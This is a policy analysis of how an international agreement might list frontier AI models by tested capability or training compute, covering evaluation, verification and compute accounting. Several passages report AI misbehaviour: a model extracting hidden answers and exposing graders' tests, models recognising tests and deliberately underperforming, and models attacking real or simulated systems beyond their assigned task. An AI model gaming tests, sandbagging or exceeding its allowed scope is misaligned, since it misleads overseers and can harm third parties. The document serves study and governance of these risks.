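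Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But according to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These failures don't refute OpenAI's finding, since a success on one target outweighs failures on others. However, OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI is withholding the names of the products it attacked while their makers repair the flaws. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) accordingly attributed the finding to OpenAI. The finding is fairly credible, and more so than a claim that Astra was harmless would have been, because it brought the company delays and extra work, although it also advertised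 how capable the model was.

An agreement could adopt the same two steps. A model would be listed provisionally, with duties to notify and contain it, when testers could not rule out the ability. The listing would become permanent once they had demonstrated it. But testing can never rule out an ability completely, so on a strict reading every model would qualify for provisional listing. The annex would need to state how much testing without finding the ability is enough to clear a model.

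### Three time horizons for one model

METR estimates how long a software task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR's estimate for Sol depends heavily on how it scores these attempts.

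| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An entry with a 24-hour limit would exclude Sol by the first estimate and cover it by the other two. Each method has a drawback. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits it with software work it didn't do, although a search for hidden answers would be relevant evidence in a test of hacking. Leaving them out removes data on several long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model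 before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A rival government would have little reason to accept a conclusion that relies on the developer's own figures. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

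### Models that recognise a test

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and "sandbagging" to mean deliberate underperformance. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so evidence of evaluation awareness is not evidence of sandbagging.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest release scored highest. The models were answering direct questions, so the results don't show how often they would think about being tested if no one asked.

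According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such thoughts in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's highest effort, the rate was 50.6%. Given those rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. In OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary programming work, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. All of these figures omit any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

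Researchers agree less about whether awareness of being tested changes results. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found no systematic influence on outcomes, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation where refusing might be the correct answer, but still carried out the hazardous instruction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

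Most of this research concerns behaviour rather than ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments closer to the problem a control list would face, in which models scored lower on capability tests after being told that high scores would bring restrictions on their deployment. A control list would tie restrictions to test scores for every model it covered. Developers and their governments would then also have a reason to want low scores, and they could train a model to underperform.

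### Restoring ability instead of proving intent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones were underperforming. The second team was right about only one of the five. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. When it was allowed to train the models further, it was right about two.

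Work from 2026 has not solved the problem of detecting deliberate underperformance. Doctors can spot faked impairment when someone scores worse than random guessing would, because the person must know the right answers to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform did not avoid correct answers in this way. Researchers have also tried to detect deception from a model's internal calculations, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that such detectors vary from model to model and generalise poorly. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being noticed and concluded that its monitors probably could not catch this reliably. These tests did not show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

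More encouragingly, a small amount of further training on the test task restored the full performance of every underperforming model in the exercise by Taylor and colleagues. This training sometimes raised the scores of the harmless models too, so it couldn't reliably identify cheats. An inspector enforcing a capability entry wouldn't need to identify them, though, because the entry would cover what the model can do. The score after training would be the relevant one whether or not anybody had cheated.

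The method may not work as well elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues built their underperforming models from one original model and used questions with clear right answers. They also caution that a model trained to hide an ability may be easier to restore than one that hides it to pursue a goal of its own. Still, the result suggests that an agreement should give inspectors the right to train a copy of the model before they score it, and that letting them send it questions over the internet would not be enough.

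### Testing a rival's model without taking it

Few governments would hand a rival the weights of their best model. They could instead run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip calculates a fingerprint, a short code derived from the weights and the program, and signs it with a secret key. If inspectors later get the same fingerprint from the model in use, they know it is the one they tested. Scher and Thiergart consider the method close to ready in principle, but they doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

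Matching fingerprints don't show that a government has no better model elsewhere. Monitoring AI chips might help find one. Scher and Thiergart also suggest looking for signs of it in the economy or the armed forces. But they warn that two important uses, hacking and AI research, would be hard to spot. Both are among the capabilities that company policies most often list.

The tester also needs to keep its questions secret, because a developer that obtained them could train its model to answer or avoid them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, protected chips already allow some tests in which one side supplies a private model and the other a private set of questions. Both sides review the code beforehand and learn only the final result. The board cautions that this would probably not be secure against every state.

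However, a final result often gives too little information. METR's estimate for Sol was 11.3 or 270 hours, depending on which successes were judged to be cheating, and METR had access to the model's reasoning. If the protected chip released only a score, neither government could check that judgement. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides jointly build an AI system they both trust to carry out sensitive tests, including further training, and to report only the conclusion. The two governments would then have to agree that this system was secure and competent.

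Hacking tests have another problem, because a successful test on real software produces a working attack. When Astra found flaws, OpenAI could report them to the software's makers, but two rival intelligence services might each prefer to keep such flaws secret. Their governments would have to either agree in advance to disclose every flaw or test on artificial targets, which give less realistic results.

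In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The best current practice corresponds to the lowest level, but governments that expect each other to cheat would presumably want the highest.

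### When the test is the danger

A model's weights already exist by the time its capabilities are tested, and the test may be the first time it uses its dangerous abilities. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had also halted external hacking evaluations.

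OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. But testers often switch such safeguards off, because a model that refuses or gets blocked doesn't show its full ability. Testing a model without safeguards is therefore more informative but also more dangerous.

Isolating the model during testing reduces the danger, and OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline throughout. But a real attacker would have internet access, as Astra did in the browser test it passed after 29 hours. Failing an offline test is therefore weaker evidence that a model would be harmless in an attacker's hands.

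Another option is to simulate the outside world. In a test described by OpenAI, the AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in which other AI models generated the responses of every system it contacted. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly prohibited internet access. No real system was at risk, but Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior. The institute also notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their tasks.

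### Joint sites, agreed protocols and inspection during training

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that rival states would jointly build and physically secure. Inspectors there could train copies of a model, read its reasoning and repeat doubtful runs, none of which is easy through a protected chip that releases only a score. Scher and Thiergart see merit in such a site for tests that need deep access, but note that it may be difficult to ensure that states send the right model. Inspectors could check for this by comparing the model's fingerprint with that of the copy in use. The site would also hold several countries' most capable models with their safeguards removed, making it an obvious target for theft, so it would need stricter isolation than OpenAI had in July.

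An agreed protocol could settle many of the disputes before the test begins. It would fix how long the testers try, how they score refusals and suspected cheating, and what happens to any flaws they discover. A genuine pass should put the model on the list, while a failure should clear only the version tested, and only for a limited period. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that the findings of company audits lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

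An international body could also inspect the checkpoints that developers save during training. Its staff could run the tests themselves and give other governments only a summary, so no government would receive a rival's weights. If an early checkpoint showed a dangerous capability, the body could require stronger containment before training continued. Otherwise, the body would need to test again, because the finished model might still have that capability. Scher and Thiergart propose tamper-resistant records of each change to a model, which could help inspectors limit how much the model changed after its last test.

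Permanent access would also give inspectors more time. Apollo had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra, and the AI Security Institute was also short of time. But permanent access would not solve the problem of proving that a model lacks an ability. Scher and Thiergart think that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out enough of a model's ability when the model or its developer is holding back. Governments that wanted protection from such systems would have to restrict them without waiting for a test result.

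## Training compute: how it is counted and checked

A government can apply an entry based on training compute before there is a model to test. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, though the developer can argue otherwise. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

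Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using such lines as a first filter. They list six useful features of training compute, but the core of their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
2. More capable models tend to be more dangerous.
3. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts.
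4. Outsiders can check the amount.

Heim and Koessler claim only that, if all four hold, a government can use compute to pick out a small number of models for closer examination and leave the rest alone. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because it predicts how well a model guesses the next word. That is only loosely related to the model's abilities, which are in turn only loosely related to harm. They would therefore use a compute threshold to trigger notification, testing and a few precautions that regulators could later lift. Tests of the finished model would help regulators decide which restrictions to keep. The EU already treats online platforms this way. Any platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its risks, whether or not anyone has shown that it does harm.

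The link between compute and capability also changes over time, as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Even if compute tracked capability perfectly, listing it in an annex would be of little use unless developers could predict the total used in training and other states could check it.

### Two ways to count the same run

One method starts from the model's design. For each token of training text, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

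Training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, apply this to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion weights, and their result implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

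The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates the words of a long text to each other. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. By either figure, Llama's training compute is roughly four times 10²⁵ and well under half of 10²⁶, so an entry with a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover it and one with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not.

The other method starts from the hardware:

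Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the run achieves, typically 20% to 60% for language models. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. If they had run at 40% utilisation for 67 days (both figures are assumed for illustration), the total would again be 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 30% utilisation it would be 2.8 × 10²⁵. Halving the number of digits in the number format typically doubles the peak speed, so an inspector who used the wrong format's peak would be off by a factor of two.

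Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Errors of this size don't matter for Llama, but they would for a model close to the threshold. The hardware method is easier to use in an international agreement because developers guard the number of chips they used less closely than a model's design or the size of its dataset. However, it can't distinguish between techniques run on the same chips, so it works best when the rules count all compute.

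Some model designs make the first formula harder to apply. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and developers count only those active weights. Other designs, still experimental, restrict weights to very simple values and replace most multiplications with additions. For these, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16. A run the size of Llama's would then count as 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the EU's threshold. But they derive 0.16 from the energy saved per operation, while in their annex they tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever the number format. Drafters would have to choose between the two methods, which give totals that differ by a factor of 38.

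### What goes into the total

Neither formula tells developers whether to count the compute used for experiments, abandoned attempts, generating data with other models, or fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first long run. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute, and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. But Heim and Koessler report that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developers have also begun to use more compute after pre-training, and Erben and colleagues put this stage's share at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1.

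One proposal for a broader count has three rules. By default, a developer includes all computation that contributes directly to updating the final model's weights. For a doubtful technique, the developer includes the computation if it updates those weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The developer excludes abandoned experiments and the preparation of ordinary datasets.

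The developer then reports an estimate by each method, and the regulator takes their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 18% above the lower one. Erben and colleagues rounded this up to 20% for their last rule, under which techniques that together use less than 20% of the total need no detailed tracking unless the regulator asks for it.

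Suppose a developer's two estimates are 0.85 × 10²⁵ and 1.19 × 10²⁵. The study's annex specifies the harmonic mean, which gives 0.992 × 10²⁵, just under the EU's threshold, while the geometric mean would give 1.006 × 10²⁵, just over it. Taking the higher estimate would be simpler and more cautious. The 20% allowance could also hide the fact that a model exceeded the threshold. A developer that reported 0.85 × 10²⁵ and left out almost a fifth of the true total would have used nearly 1.06 × 10²⁵. The hardware estimate should reveal the omission, since it normally includes everything the chips did. These margins are tolerable for a duty to notify, but a prohibition would need tighter ones.

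The default matters for systems trained by self-play, such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search through possible continuations and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from the result. The search depended on the model's current state, so Erben and colleagues would count it. If developers could leave it out, the total would fall by a factor of about 540.

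Distillation is harder to classify. In the version that Erben and colleagues include, a new "student" model learns from the probabilities that a finished "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. They would count the compute used to produce these probabilities, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher instead generates ordinary text, which the developer stores and could use to train other models, they would treat the text as a dataset and not count the compute used to produce it.

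The table applies these rules to a hypothetical student model with 70 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher. Running the teacher takes two operations per weight for each token, or 0.81 × 10²⁵ FLOP for all 10 trillion tokens.

| Case | What the developer adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher writes reusable text | The student's training | 0.42 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
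| The teacher supplies probabilities | The student's training and the running of the teacher | 1.23 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The rules also count the teacher's training | All of the above and the 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The same student could therefore be below the threshold or five times over it. Even the distinction between text and probabilities is disputable. If the teacher and the training text are fixed, the teacher's probabilities are the same for every student, and a developer could store and reuse them like text. By the study's own test, they arguably shouldn't count.

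EU guidance is stricter. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models include an annex on training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produces. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that a distilled model's total also includes the original model's compute, as in the last row of the table. A separate test applies to companies that modify someone else's model, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the threshold as more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out,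 and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An international annex would have no such court unless its members created one, so its text would need to settle more of these cases.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would prevent the developer in the example from getting under the threshold by storing the teacher's text first. But it would be hard to count consistently. A developer might generate ten answers to each question and keep only the best. If the rules included the rejected answers, the compute counted for the student's data would be ten times higher. A developer that bought the same data from another company might not know how much compute went into it, and an inspector often couldn't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

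Combined models raise similar problems. If a developer averages the weights of several separately trained models into one, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute unique to each. If the developer instead uses existing models as parts of a larger one that activates only some parts at a time, they would count only the compute of the largest part. Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁶ FLOP in the first case and 10²⁵ in the second. They acknowledge that developers could use the second rule to hide compute, and would revisit it if that happened.

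The regulator can also decide whether developers must count small amounts of compute that have large effects. Erben and colleagues describe a case in which developers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 405B on pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Counting it would hardly change the total, so a regulator concerned about a new ability would do better to ask for a capability test.

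### How early a developer knows

Large training runs are expensive enough that companies plan them carefully. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, not including staff or earlier experiments. Before training starts, developers can calculate the total compute from the planned number of weights and tokens. Interruptions don't change the total much. During Llama 3's training, hardware failed about every three hours, but this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

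Developers can estimate a run's training compute more reliably as its start approaches. Three to twelve months ahead, when they plan their data centres, they have only an approximate idea of the model's size. They usually settle the design one to three months ahead and test it in small experiments two to six weeks ahead. Erben and colleagues say that developers commit chips to the run between a few days and four weeks before it begins, and recommend that developers first notify the regulator at that point. Developers would send more information when training is complete and again when the model is final.

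Developers know the total compute for a single planned run in advance. They are less likely to know it when they train a model continuously, with no clear beginning or end. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should then arise when a developer commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. Plans can also change. A developer that declared a run of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross the EU's threshold by training for about 11% longer, so an entry should require a new notice before the run exceeds its declared size.

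A few weeks is enough time for a regulator to ask about security and testing plans, but the regulator can't examine a model that doesn't exist yet. If an entry required approval instead of notification, the regulator would need the plans earlier, when the estimates are less certain.

### Checking a declared run

Current rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify these figures. So the premise that outsiders can check compute describes what governments could do more than what they do now.

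The simplest check is to compare the two estimates. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a breach. But the developer supplies both sets of figures and can falsify them together. If Meta had wanted to hide how much compute it used to train Llama, it could have reported a quarter of the training tokens and a quarter of the days. Both formulas would then have given about 0.95 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the EU's threshold.

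An inspector therefore needs evidence from someone else. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A general duty to share these records with regulators is still a proposal. The records would usually give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. Software can help identify training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites 95% accuracy with cooperative users, but says nobody has systematically tested such software against users who disguise their work.

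Cloud records are also less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, or when a government controls both. A customer could split a run among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which puts much of the evidence beyond the EU's reach. An international agreement could help if the countries hosting those data centres joined it.

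Inspectors could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Such a result would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a false declaration, because better data or distillation might explain it.

Rival states would probably want stronger verification. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre records what its chips have done, and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that too little chip time remains for a prohibited run. For example, 20,000 H100 chips provide 2 million chip-days in 100 days. If inspectors could account for 95% of that time, the remaining 100,000 chip-days would allow about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is well below 10²⁵, but three such data centres working together could just exceed it. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained time across the whole country, and perhaps across several.

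Inspectors could verify the records by repeating parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such centre exists yet. A cruder option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, which requires little outside traffic, but it couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. They think engineers could limit the connections this way with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

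### Finding an undeclared run

To find an undeclared training run, inspectors first have to find the chips that could have carried it out. A register of large clusters, which are groups of connected chips, could help. The revoked US order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Meta's 16,384 chips had about a sixth of that capacity, but they were enough for a run almost four times the EU's limit. At 40% utilisation, they could have passed the order's 10²⁶-operation reporting limit for training runs in about six months. A register for an international list would need a much lower cluster limit, which would cover many more data centres.

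The US order also required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who used their services to train large models. Banks already check their customers in a similar way to prevent money laundering. The cloud checks don't cover organisations that own their chips, and a customer that one provider turns away can go to another.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, so new ones are much easier to track than old ones. Millions were already in use when they wrote in 2024, and they knew of no central record of where those chips were. Governments would have to declare their existing stocks, let inspectors count samples, and perhaps accept cameras to show that chips had not left the building. Inspectors could do all of this with current technology, but governments have not agreed to let them in.

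Without access, governments can use satellites, heat sensors and electricity records to look for data centres. Large training runs draw a lot of power for long periods, but so do climate simulations and other scientific computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring leads to one being mistaken for the other. Hidden runs may also use smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Llama 3.1 405B is 40 times that size, so this doesn't show that the largest runs can be spread out too. However, a state trying to hide a run would accept some loss of efficiency.

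Chips that reported their own activity would solve many of these problems. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its makers intended them for finding faults, and a hostile owner could tamper with them. Ansari says secure meters still need research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Reporting a chip's location is closer to practical. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres. This method doesn't show what the chip is doing, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device can then answer in its place.

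Employees could reveal the location and purpose of a hidden training run. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, though Erben and colleagues leave open whether these are sufficient for reports about compute. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and staff interviews to be effective for many kinds of agreement. A secret government project would be the hardest case, because the state responsible for protecting the whistleblower would be breaking the agreement itself. Members could offer whistleblowers asylum and let them report directly to the international body, but inspectors could not rely on anyone coming forward.

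## Why a fixed compute line changes its meaning over time

A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP stays the same while developers learn to get more capability out of each operation. A model trained just below the limit in 2026 may be far more capable than one trained just above it in 2023. The largest developers also keep buying more chips, so a limit that once covered a handful of models comes to cover many. Both trends make the assumptions behind a compute entry less reliable: that more compute makes models more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous.

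### What 10²⁵ FLOP buys two years later

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast it grew. The tests measured how well language models predict the next word in two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, so each year the same score took roughly a third of the compute it had taken the year before.

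Other estimates go much higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Dividing the original compute by the rate once for each year that passes shows what that rate does to a fixed limit. In the table, 3 is the rounded estimate by Ho and colleagues, 60 is the top of Barnett's range, and 6 and 16 are illustrative values in between.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute for the same ability after two years, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP | Time until the same ability takes a tenth of the compute |
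|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 7 months |

Even in the top row, a developer could match a listed model two years later with about a ninth of the compute that put it on the list. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, which puts the two-year figure between 3.6 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

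The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training and text prediction, so their figure leaves out anything developers do to a model afterwards. If a new post-training technique cuts the necessary compute tenfold, a study that includes post-training will find a much faster rate for that year than one that doesn't.

The choice of years matters too, because progress has come in a few jumps, and a yearly rate spreads them over many quieter years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text.

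The same study found that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. For tiny models, comparable to transformers trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations it tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with the LSTM. The rate that Ho and colleagues found would compound to a factor of about 90,000 over eleven years. The table assumes the same rate at every size, so its lower rows may well exaggerate how far the compute needed for a dangerous model could fall. Experiments at the largest scale would help to settle the rate, but Erben and colleagues point out that these are prohibitively expensive.

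A drafter therefore can't write a reliable correction into the annex, such as "divide the limit by three every January". If the right divisor were 16, the corrected limit would be about 28 times too high after two years.

### When the better model uses less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including programming and search. It also very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), though the exact amounts for both models are uncertain. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT.

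The explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and gets a score for each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that scored well more likely. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Around September 2024, they found ways to make much better use of the later stage. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could then cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

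Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further. The new techniques would cut the pre-training cost to $20 million, so the total would fall by a factor of about nine. By the same proportion, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU's limit, would shrink to about 5.4 × 10²⁴, just over half the limit, and produce a model that performs equally well. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies from test to test.

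Epoch AI counts only the final training run in this comparison. It thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. A rule that leaves out experiments therefore misses much of the work that makes the final run efficient.

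GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold in total. Some of the models that used the most compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat competitors' best models.

This doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reinforcement learning is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would close a hundredfold gap with pre-training in eight months, after which further growth would need a much larger total compute budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. If that is right, the link between compute and ability weakened for a generation of models and then partly recovered. But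 a regulator who relied on the link during that generation would have given more attention to the weaker model.

Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that compute limits would fail entirely if developers kept reusing the same pre-trained models and improved them with further training that takes little compute. They saw no signs of this in the evidence at the time. GPT-5 is a partial counterexample because its ability came largely from this later training, but OpenAI still had to pre-train a large model first.

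### More ability after training, and training in many places

A finished model can also improve without further training. Its user can let it reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. A limit on training compute doesn't count this extra work, which is called inference compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference.

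Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match it by reasoning longer or trying repeatedly. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, and would surely vary by task. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily tell which one succeeded, as with breaking into a computer, and less when checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory.

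Drafters could also limit inference, but that limit would be harder to enforce. Barnett estimates that a model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. They might still help a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative cloud companies. In an agreement between rival states, however, the operator could be the government that inspectors suspect.

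Some dangerous uses may need so much inference that only a large data centre can provide it. Barnett notes that inspectors might then already be watching the chips involved. But the duty would have to cover what those chips run, and an entry that names only training compute wouldn't give inspectors the right to check this.

In distributed training, a developer splits one run among several sites. The total number of operations doesn't fall, so the run is still over the limit, but each site may be too small to require monitoring. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could also look for the traffic patterns of a distributed run, although a competent developer might disguise them.

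### Hooker's objection and the case for a filter

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute limits in a 2024 essay. Ansari quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She challenges both the link between compute and ability and the link between ability and danger.

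Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on the essay, supports the first part by comparing models. Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many weights, and Aya 23 8B outperformed the 176-billion-weight BLOOM. Cleaner data, better designs and further training can all improve a model without a matching increase in compute.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they use the number of weights rather than training compute. By the usual formula, a model with 8 billion weights takes as much compute to train as one with 180 billion if it trains on 22.5 times as much text. Some of the small models' advantage may come from compute that the comparisons leave out. The broader claim still holds, since GPT-5 probably beat GPT-4.5 with less total compute.

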